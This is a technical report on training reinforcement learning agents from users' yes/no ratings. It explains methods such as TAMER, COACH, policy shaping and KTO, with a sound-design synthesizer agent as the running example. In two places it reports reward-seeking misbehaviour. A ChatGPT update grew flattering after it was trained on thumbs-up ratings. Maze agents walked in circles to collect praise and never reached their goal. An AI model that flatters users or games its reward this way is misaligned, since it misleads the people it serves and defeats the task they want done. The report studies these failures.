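# Training deep reinforcement learning agents from users' yes/no ratings

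## Background: an agent, a user and two buttons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent does something, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. In the best-known cases, the score comes from a rule that can be written in advance, such as the points in a video game or a win at Go. Much of what people want from a machine has no such rule. For example, a sound designer cannot give a formula for the right sound for a scene, but can usually recognise it on hearing it. The designer can therefore provide the score instead, most easily by pressing one of two buttons, yes or no.

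### An agent at the dials

A synthesizer might have ten dials, each with a hundred positions. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent, built for professional sound designers, that turns such dials while the user listens.

The state is the current position of all ten dials, given as ten numbers between 0 and 1. An action moves one dial one step up or down, so the agent usually has twenty actions to choose from. The reward is the user's answer as a number, for example +1 for yes and −1 for no. The policy is the rule that picks the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, a function that assigns to each state a probability for every possible action. An untrained policy gives all twenty moves about the same probability, so the sound changes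 more or less at random. If the agent then moves a filter dial from 0.42 to 0.43 and the user presses yes, training raises the probability of that move in that state, and if the user presses no, training lowers it.

The standard goal is a policy that makes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the next, and so on, and γ (the discount factor) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, the best policy may pass through some dull sounds on the way to a good region of the dials. With γ at 0, only the next rating matters. Scurto and colleagues took the short-sighted option, and their reason bears on everything that follows: planning for the long run assumes that the user's ratings will stay consistent for the whole session.

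The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning refers to a neural network with many layers, which takes the place of the table used in small problems. Ten dials with a hundred positions each allow 100¹⁰ settings, or 1 followed by twenty zeros. Users gave an average of 235 ratings in a typical session, so a table with one row per setting would stay almost entirely blank. The team's first prototype used a table, which they kept manageable by cutting each dial to three positions, but some users found this too coarse. A network takes the dial positions as input and generalizes, so a yes at one setting, even a mistaken one, also shifts its output at similar settings.

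A reward model is a network that predicts the rating a user would give. The agent can use these predictions at every step, including the many steps at which the user presses neither button, so it can train on far more steps than a user would be willing to rate.

A replay buffer stores past ratings, each with the state and action it referred to. The learner repeatedly draws ratings from the buffer at random, so one button press produces many small corrections to the network.

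With these two parts, the number of steps an agent takes is separate from the number of ratings a user must give. An agent is rating-efficient if it reaches a given performance with few ratings, however many steps it takes.

### Three signals with one name

Researchers use the phrase "binary feedback" for three different signals, all of which reach the computer as a 0 or a 1.

In the strict sense, a binary rating is a user's yes or no to a single output, such as one button press for one sound. In a pairwise comparison, the user hears two sounds and picks the better one. Annotators sometimes mark their choice on a finer scale, with eight levels running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the mark to a binary signal before they train a reward model on it. An automatic check uses a program instead of a user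 to test the output and return pass or fail, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A script that rejected any synthesizer sound above a loudness limit would also be an automatic check.

A 1 means something different in each case. The winner of a comparison may still be bad, because a user who dislikes both sounds can still pick one. A yes to a single sound means it passed the user's threshold, but nobody else knows where that threshold is, and it may move between the tenth sound and the hundredth. An automatic check has a fixed threshold, but it only works for qualities that somebody can program, which excludes taste in sounds. The rest of this report is about binary ratings, which the user gives with the two buttons.

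Yes/no ratings are attractive because they are quick to give and cheap to collect. When Scurto and colleagues tried their first prototype on four people, three of them pressed a button about every 2.6 seconds. None of the four could see the dials or needed to know what the dials did, and all said they forgot about the settings and paid attention to the sound. Rating an output also takes less skill than producing one. By Lambert's account, a serious effort to collect human judgements for a language model takes detailed written instructions, outside contractors and hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Commercial products can instead collect ratings from people already using them, through a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer.

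People who could only give yes/no ratings complained about what they couldn't express. The prototype's users wanted to distinguish "I like" from "I really like", which they couldn't do with a +1. One pointed out that a no might mean that a sound was worse than the previous one or that it was bad in itself. A tester of the later version wanted to say what the agent should change, such as the harmonic richness. Some button presses were hardly judgements at all. One participant used the minus button as a command to change the sound, and another sometimes clicked just to see whether anything would happen.

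### From hand-given rewards to thumbs-up data

People were training software with hand-given rewards well before deep learning. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) list Cobot, a software agent whose reward function many users built up together, among the earliest examples. The most influential method came from Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in the late 2000s. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent and scores its behaviour as it happens, and the agent fits a model to the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains that TAMER treats ratings as readings of a reward function, while a later method, COACH, treats them as judgements of how the agent's recent behaviour compares with the behaviour the trainer wants. Under COACH's interpretation, a trainer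 could answer yes to a move by a clumsy agent and no to the same move by a skilled one.

TAMER had worked only where a few numbers could describe the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep network and added a replay buffer for the ratings. The synthesizer agent uses the same design.

Deep learning from comparisons began in the same year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the observation that deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could score. They therefore trained a reward model and let the agent practise against that. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked which was better, or that the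 two were equal, or that they could not compare them. The reward model assigned a number to each moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. If both clips' total predicted rewards rise by the same amount, the probability does not change, so comparisons alone can determine how far apart two clips are but cannot determine how good either one is.

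Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks and the reward model learned from them equally well. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair and saw less than 1% of the agent's behavior. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the agent a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

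Developers of language models took up this method from 2019 onwards. The same terms apply to a simpler setup, in which the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode usually ends there. Lambert traces the method from the first experiments to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, and then to ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI said it had used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small differences in data collection. Developers later used automatic checks alongside comparisons, mainly for mathematics and code, while single ratings played a minor part throughout.

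Yes/no ratings have come back through products, where companies can collect them in bulk. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart that a user can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model to predict the heart, counting its absence as a 0, and combined the prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), also trained models to predict users' reactions, but found the reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of these models, for thumbs-up and for whether the user kept talking, to select training examples, and kept comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward.

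In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the model markedly more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. One of several changes in the update was to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings probably amplified the problem, since users can favour agreeable answers.

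The code editor Cursor provides a clear example. Its Tab model suggests edits, which the programmer either accepts or doesn't. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The policy therefore gets the highest average reward by showing a suggestion only when acceptance is more than 25% likely. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can use users' responses to produce an improved version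 as often as every five hours.

### Few ratings and an unsettled user

Cursor uses each rating only once. Its training method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so the company collects a fresh batch after each update. It can do this because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user at the synthesizer gives a couple of hundred ratings in a sitting, and an agent trained on each one only once would probably learn little. Scurto and colleagues therefore stored the ratings and trained on them repeatedly, as Warnell and colleagues had done before them.

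Using a rating repeatedly assumes that it still holds. Lambert mentions that even paid annotators' preferences can shift as they work through a long series of examples, while the reward model treats each judgement as independent. The assumption is more doubtful in sound design, where people often begin without a definite goal and find one by trying things.

Suppose a user wants a "warm" sound. The first sounds are harsh, and she presses yes to anything muffled. Forty sounds later, a bright, plucked tone turns up by accident, and she realizes that this is what the piece needs. Her early ratings accurately reflected a preference that was still forming, but nothing in the buffer marks them as out of date, and a random draw is as likely to pick one of them as one of her latest. Discarding her first thirty ratings would lose about an eighth of the data from a typical session, but keeping them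 means the network goes on training towards muffled sounds that she no longer wants.

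## What a yes or no tells the learning algorithm

When the user at the synthesizer presses yes, the computer stores the dial settings, the agent's move and a 1. Before the agent can learn from that record, its designer has to decide what the 1 measures. It could measure how much the user likes the move, whether the agent is doing better than before, or whether the move was the right one. Each interpretation leads to a different formula, and the same yes can make a move more likely under one formula and less likely under another.

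### A score to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the paper that sets out TAMER, suppose that the trainer has a function H(s,a), the rating they would give to action a in state s. The agent keeps an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s,a), and repeats three steps:

1. Read the rating h that has come in since the last step. If there is none, go to step 3.
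2. Work out the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), for the move just made, and shift the model's weights a little so that the error shrinks.
3. Look at the new state and take the action with the highest Ĥ.

The agent never looks ahead, so the discount factor γ is 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already looked ahead, since someone who approves of where a Tetris piece has landed is thinking of the pieces to come. Learning then becomes ordinary curve fitting, with the ratings as data. The ratings that Ĥ predicts can be far off as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, because the agent uses only the ranking.

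Nine people who knew nothing about the algorithm used two keys to teach TAMER agents to play Tetris. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games.

The agent always takes its top-scoring action, yet it still explores, because each no lowers the score of a bad action until another action scores higher. Knox and Stone point out that this fails if the user doesn't know the value of some actions. That is a serious limitation for sound design, where the user may not know what most dial settings sound like.

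They also suspected that H changes over time, because a trainer will probably raise their standards as the agent improves and say no to behavior they used to approve. They had not tested this, but they recommended learning methods that could adapt to such changes.

### A verdict on current behaviour

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) starts from that suspicion. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that a rating resembles a quantity called the advantage:

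A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the sum it can expect if it also uses that policy to choose the first action. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is therefore positive when an action is expected to earn more than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is expected to earn less.

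Suppose a dog can reach its goal by a short path worth 10, a detour worth 6, or a route worth 2 that tramples the flower beds. If the dog nearly always tramples the flowers, V is about 2 and the detour has an advantage of +4. Once it nearly always takes the short path, V is about 10 and the same detour has an advantage of −4.

COACH puts the user's rating f where the advantage would stand in a standard learning rule:

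θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, α is the step size, π(s,a) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. A yes moves the weights in that direction and a no moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for common actions collecting more ratings than rare ones. The algorithm has no model of the user, so the agent has nothing to learn from when the user leaves.

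MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea behind COACH with a virtual dog and participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, one group of participants saw it go straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the shortest safe path. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings participants gave its first step on a slider from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour twice, and −10.8 from those who had seen the shortest safe path.

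If these people had been given two buttons instead of a slider, many in the first group would have answered yes to the same step that many in the other two groups answered no to. The ratings varied a lot within each group, though, and the first group's positive average only just passed a one-sided significance test. The advantage formula also predicts a rating of about zero from people who had seen the detour twice, since the dog was doing what it always did, but they gave the harshest ratings. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's recent behaviour, but weaker evidence that they follow the advantage.

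Deep COACH, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, uses the same rule with a neural network and ratings of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means the user did nothing. These ratings don't show the size of the advantage, so a huge improvement and a barely noticeable one cause the same kind of update.

Deep COACH also reuses old ratings, even though it treats each rating as feedback on the policy at the time. To adjust for changes in the policy, it stores the probability that the policy gave to each action at the time, and multiplies the later update by the current probability divided by the stored one. If the agent took a move with probability 0.5 when the user said yes, and would now take it with probability 0.05, the old yes counts for a tenth as much. This could reduce the effect of outdated ratings, but only after the policy has become less likely to take the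 rated actions.

### A vote for the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat a yes as evidence that the action was correct. Let C be the probability that a rating is right, and let D be the number of yeses minus the number of noes for one action in one state. If the action is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone rates it, the probability that it is right is

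C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

If a user's ratings are right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), one yes gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, and three yeses raise it to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. If C is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many ratings the user gives, because the ratings are no more accurate than chance.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that this is only an approximation, because someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again.

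Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has only one right action, which suits a maze better than it suits taste in sounds. The probability of choosing an action is then proportional to its C^D multiplied by (1 − C) raised to the sum of D over all the other actions, so a yes for one action makes the others less likely. If two actions have two yeses each, the first formula gives each a probability of 0.94, while the second splits the choice evenly between them.

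Cederborg and colleagues saw a related problem with a simulated teacher for a small Pac-Man game. The teacher was based on one winning strategy and gave a no to moves that belonged to other winning strategies. Agents learned better from the data of 26 human volunteers, with average scores of 462 and 413 on two boards, compared with 444 and 372 for the simulated teacher and 426 and 354 with no teacher.

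In both studies the agent also learned from the game's own score, and it multiplied the probabilities from the two sources. Griffith and colleagues used simulated teachers throughout. On a scale where 0 is the agent without a teacher and 1 is the best possible total, policy shaping with a perfect teacher reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in the road-crossing game Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for turning the ratings into extra reward. With a teacher who rated half the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still led in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it did worse than a method that added the ratings to the agent's own scores for each action.

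The synthesizer has no game score to supplement the ratings, and its users will almost never rate the same move in the same state twice, so counting votes requires pooling similar states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to do this. They treat the correctness of each action as a hidden variable that influences the ratings. They tested the method only in simulation.

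### The same five responses under each formula

Suppose the agent has only two moves, filter up and filter down, and it moves up five times from the same setting. The user says yes three times, then does nothing, then says no. The table below uses a TAMER model with a step size of 0.5, a COACH policy with a single weight θ and a step size of 1, and policy shaping with C = 0.8. The COACH policy chooses "up" with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ).

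| User's response | TAMER: predicted rating of "up" | COACH: probability of "up" | Policy shaping: probability that "up" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| yes | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| yes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| nothing | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| no | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The methods agree on direction until the last row, where a single "no" has very different effects. TAMER had predicted 0.88 and received −1, so the error is large and the prediction drops below zero. "Down" is unrated and still at 0, so the agent now moves down. COACH shifts its weight by as much as it would have for another "yes", but in the opposite direction. In policy shaping, the "no" cancels one "yes".

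If the no had come first, policy shaping would still end at 0.94 and COACH at 0.72, but TAMER would end at 0.81. TAMER in this form therefore gives the latest rating the most weight, which helps if the user has changed her mind and hurts if she pressed the wrong button. Much of this is due to the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the original sequence ends at 0.14 and the agent keeps moving up.

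A replay buffer removes the effect of the order in which ratings arrive. A network that trains on random draws from these four ratings will settle near their average of 0.5, whether the no came first or last. This applies to Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER agent and to the synthesizer agent.

### A label on a whole answer

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer applies to hundreds of words at once. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model directly on such labels, without a separate reward model or pairs of answers to compare. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

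For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. If r is positive, training has made this answer more likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

λ_yes · [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for an answer with a yes, and

λ_no · [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for an answer with a no.

The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives, so it measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. Training uses a rough estimate of z from a batch of examples and holds it constant during the update. To reduce the loss on an answer rated yes, the model has to raise that answer's probability by more than it has shifted its answers in general. The constant β sets how soon further increases stop reducing the loss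 much, and the two λ weights can make up for a shortage of yeses or noes.

Because σ flattens out at both ends, the update is largest when r is close to z. When β(r − z) is 4 or −4, the update is about a fourteenth as large. A label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned therefore has little effect. This limits the damage from a mistaken thumbs-up, but the model also learns slowly from a correct label when its estimate of an answer is badly wrong.

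KTO accounts for the user's threshold by treating a yes as "better than the reference point". The reference point is calculated from the model's probabilities and has no direct connection to the standard any particular user has in mind. The method also cannot identify which sentence in a response led to the yes.

### When the praise stops

People tend to praise a new behaviour and then stop once the learner does it habitually. This fits the advantage formula well. As the probability of an action approaches 1, V(s) approaches Q(s,a), so the advantage approaches zero and no more praise is needed. Under COACH, the agent makes no update when it receives no rating, so the habit stays as it is.

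An agent trained with TAMER can unlearn a correct behaviour when praise for it fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving a rapid burst of rewards, which the program added up into one large number. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was much lower than the model had predicted for staying still, so the update lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. With COACH, by contrast, any positive rating strengthens the behaviour.

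This failure depends on ratings that vary in strength. If every yes is +1, a prediction that starts at 0 and moves part of the way towards each rating never goes above 1, so another yes can't lower it. The problem returns if the program records silence as 0. In the table above, a silent step would then have lowered TAMER's prediction from 0.88 to 0.44, and a satisfied user who stopped pressing buttons would slowly erase the habit she liked.

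The original TAMER skips the update when no rating arrives. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because the agent was good enough. Most of their Tetris trainers did stop by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

Silence may contain information. In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man that paused after each move so that they could press a key for "correct" or "bad". They pressed neither for 30% of the moves. Agents learned better when the researchers counted these moves as good than when they counted them as bad. This held even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

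Counting silence as a yes may have worked better than counting it as a no more because of the moves in the videos than because people meant silence as approval. The videos showed better-than-random play, and when the researchers replaced the teachers' data with a yes for every move, that also worked better than a no for every move.

Developers of code editors can have good reason to count a suggestion as rejected unless the programmer accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, so most programmers who want it will probably accept it. But the system also records a rejection when a programmer stops to think for eleven seconds.

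### Walking in circles for praise

TAMER looks only one step ahead. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a good reason to be careful about changing this, which is that people give more praise than criticism. Of 46 people who had trained agents in earlier studies, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the last had given equal amounts. Eight of them had been training Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

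Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and collect an average reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the circle is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99), or 50. With γ at 1, its value has no limit. Reaching the goal ends the session and therefore the praise, so an agent that is good at maximising its total reward will avoid the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

They tested it with online participants who taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The shortest route took 19 steps. Each participant trained an agent with one of five values of γ, from 0 to 1, and the agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Even among participants who gave mostly negative ratings, half created such a loop. The agents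 that never reached the goal also tended to have received the most positive ratings relative to negative ones, which makes sense only if praise helped keep them away.

Setting γ to 0 avoids the problem, which supports the short-sighted design of the synthesizer agent, although its makers chose it for a different reason. Knox and Stone also tried sending the robot back to the start when it reached the water and letting the ratings continue. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the praise, and agents with γ at 0.99 did at least as well as the short-sighted ones.

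The successful agents with γ at 0.99 had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started these 19 agents from each of ten squares off the usual route, and 18 of them reached the water every time. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent with γ below 0.9 did.

An agent that looks only one step ahead never learns the goal of its moves, so the user has to teach every one. Looking further ahead avoided this problem in the maze, which was small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square many times per step. But when the researchers used a planner that concentrated on squares near the robot, as larger problems would require, performance dropped sharply, apparently because the planner assigned higher values to familiar squares with some praise than to distant ones with none.

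### Which ratings COACH can learn from

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) works out what COACH learns under three rating rules. The user gives the immediate reward for each step, gives 1 when the action matches a target policy and 0 when it doesn't, or gives the advantage.

The original COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two kinds of user, because its updates ignore γ and the agent behaves as if γ were 1. In one example, the agent chooses between a path worth 10 almost at once and another worth 4 at first and about 14 in total. The second path is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH favours it whatever the value of γ.

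Their modified version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. They prove that, for all three kinds of rating, it converges to a policy that small changes can't improve, or occasionally to a saddle point. The proof requires perfectly consistent ratings. For ratings of 1 and 0, they also assume that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for collecting ratings, and then show that this best policy is the one the user had in mind.

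If ratings measure advantage, an agent gains nothing by walking in circles. The advantages of later actions average out to zero under the current policy, so only an action's own rating affects its expected update. A user who praises only improvement will stop praising the agent for circling once it does so routinely.

Ratings of 1 and 0 are less safe than the proof suggests. The proof assumes an endless session, in which the user's target policy earns a 1 at every step and no policy can earn more. If the session ends at a goal 19 steps away, the target policy earns about 17.4 with γ at 0.99. An agent that steps forwards and backwards forever, getting a 1 for every forward step, earns about 50. Changing the 0 to a −1 cuts that total to about 0.5, so going to the goal earns more. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of rating in Shah and colleagues' own test on a ten-by-ten grid, so the problem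 need not appear every time.

The factor γ^t has another drawback for a user whose preference is still forming. In one unbroken session with γ at 0.99, the update at step 235 would count for less than a tenth as much as the first. Her earliest ratings would therefore get the most weight, even though she was less sure then of what she wanted.

### Ratings that arrive late

Users take time to notice a move, judge it and press a button, so the agent may have moved on before the rating arrives. The program then has to work out which move the rating was for. Knox and Stone divided each rating among the agent's recent steps, according to how likely it was that the user was rating each one. In one of their tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The latest step then gets none of the credit, the one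 before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each.

The robot version of COACH assigns a rating to the action six steps (0.2 seconds) earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of past update directions that shrinks by a factor λ at every step. With λ at 0.95, an action from one second further back has about a fifth of the full weight. MacGlashan and colleagues added a button worth +4 with λ at 0.9999, so that the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions with one press. They taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. After that, it went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this task because it spread each rating over less than a second. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both algorithms worked.

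*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked well in the video game Minecraft. Deep COACH's buffer stores each rating with the unrated steps that led up to it, so later training can still apply part of the rating to those steps.

None of these settings would suit a user who listens to a sound for three seconds before she rates it. If the dials keep moving while she listens, a program that looks back less than a second will apply her rating to the wrong move. The simplest solution is to hold each sound until she answers, much as Cederborg and colleagues paused Pac-Man, though she will then hear fewer sounds. This problem doesn't arise in Cursor's editor, because each acceptance or rejection applies to a particular suggestion.

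### What a yes is worth

A designer who turns ratings into rewards has to choose a number for each rating. Suppose a yes gives a reward of a and a no gives −b. If the chance of a yes is p, the average reward is ap − b(1 − p), which is above zero when p is greater than b / (a + b). With +1 and −1, that threshold is 50%. Cursor's threshold of 25% means that one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones.

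Jackson and colleagues say that their actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the file. They contrast their approach with one that GitHub's Copilot used in 2022, in which a separate small model scored each situation from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. The editor showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Their best guess is that the score predicted acceptance, which would make the approach similar to TAMER. Cursor instead trains the model that writes the suggestions, so that it produces fewer bad ones. Releasing each new version and collecting fresh ratings for it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

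The threshold matters for Cursor because its model can show nothing and get a guaranteed reward of 0, but the synthesizer agent always has to make a move. If that agent looks only one step ahead and every move gets a rating, its best choice is the move most likely to get a yes, whatever the values of a and b. Those values do matter if a move with no rating counts as 0, or if the agent adds up ratings over many steps, as the agent stepping back and forth near its goal did.

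The values assigned to yes and no also matter when ratings are combined with another source of reward. Griffith and colleagues tried several values for a yes in a method that added ratings to the agent's own estimates. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped when the simulated teacher was right 80% of the time, but it made learning much worse than having no teacher when the teacher was right 55% of the time. Griffith and colleagues present policy shaping as a way to avoid choosing such a value. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that counting yeses and noes still turns them into values.

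In policy shaping, each yes adds log(C / (1 − C)) to the log-odds that the action is right, and each no subtracts the same amount, where C is the probability that the user's rating is correct. The value of a yes therefore depends on the user's reliability, which a designer can at least try to measure. A yes adds 1.39 if the user is right 80% of the time and 0.20 if the user is right 55% of the time, so it takes about seven yeses from the second user to match one from the first.

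## How much a few hundred ratings can teach

Even a user who never makes a mistake can give only a limited number of ratings. The people who tried the first synthesizer prototype pressed a button about every 2.6 seconds, and at that pace 235 ratings take about ten minutes. How much an agent can learn in that time depends on how much information each rating contains and how much the agent has learned from other sources.

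Rating efficiency measures only how many ratings an agent needs, so a rating-efficient agent may still need many steps in its environment. This is a good trade when the environment is a simulator, because simulated steps take little time and effort to run.

Asking for fewer ratings doesn't always save the user time. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for only 40 or 48 pairwise comparisons per learning method, with two methods to a session. The sessions still took 60 to 90 minutes, or about a minute per comparison. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged a pair in a few seconds, so most of that minute was probably spent on something other than judging.

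### The information in one rating

A rating that the program could have predicted teaches it little. If the chance of a yes is p, the average information in one rating is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The table applies this to a session of 235 ratings.

| Share of outputs the user accepts | Bits per rating, at most | Bits in 235 ratings, at most |
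|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 235 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 170 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 110 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 33 |

When a user accepts 2% of outputs, a yes gives 5.6 bits of information, but only one rating in fifty is a yes. Each no gives 0.03 bits, because a no was already likely. If the user accepts 98% of outputs, the figures are the same with yes and no swapped. These are upper limits, and ratings that may be wrong give less information.

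More ratings can therefore mean less information. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted objects in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates around them. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group had to answer after every third crate, and the other answered whenever they liked.

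The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 ratings each, 93% of them positive. The group that rated when they chose gave an average of 5.2, 78% of them positive. By the formula above, that is at most about 3.4 bits per person from the prompted group and 4.0 bits from the other. The volunteered ratings also agreed better with how safe people later said they had felt. However, the prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged people to answer yes, and no robot learned from these ratings.

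### Ten dials and one favourite

Identifying one of the synthesizer's 10²⁰ possible settings takes log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits of information. In theory, 235 yes/no ratings could supply up to 235 bits, more than three times as many.

But suppose the user likes exactly one setting, and the program can play her only one sound at a time. Almost every answer is no, and each no rules out a single setting, so after 235 ratings the program has ruled out only 235 of the 10²⁰ settings and learned practically nothing. At 2.6 seconds a rating, finding the setting she likes would take about four trillion years on average.

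Suppose instead that each dial has its own limit, and she accepts any sound in which no dial is above its limit. There are again 10²⁰ possible tastes, so the program still has to learn 66 bits. If it starts from a sound she accepts, it can adjust one dial at a time and halve the range of possible limits for that dial with each rating. That takes at most seven ratings per dial, or 70 altogether.

The second user is easier to learn from because her answer about one sound is evidence about many similar sounds, so the program can generalize. The program also starts from a sound she accepts, so when it moves a dial, she is about equally likely to say yes or no. Real tastes are more complicated, since the right level for one dial usually depends on the others. A neural network also doesn't search by repeatedly halving the possibilities. Still, every successful method below depends on generalization,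 a good starting point, or both.

### Deep TAMER

The synthesizer agent's design comes from Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues tested on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The state for Deep TAMER's agent was the last two screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. A network would need far more than a few hundred ratings to learn from them alone which pixels mattered.

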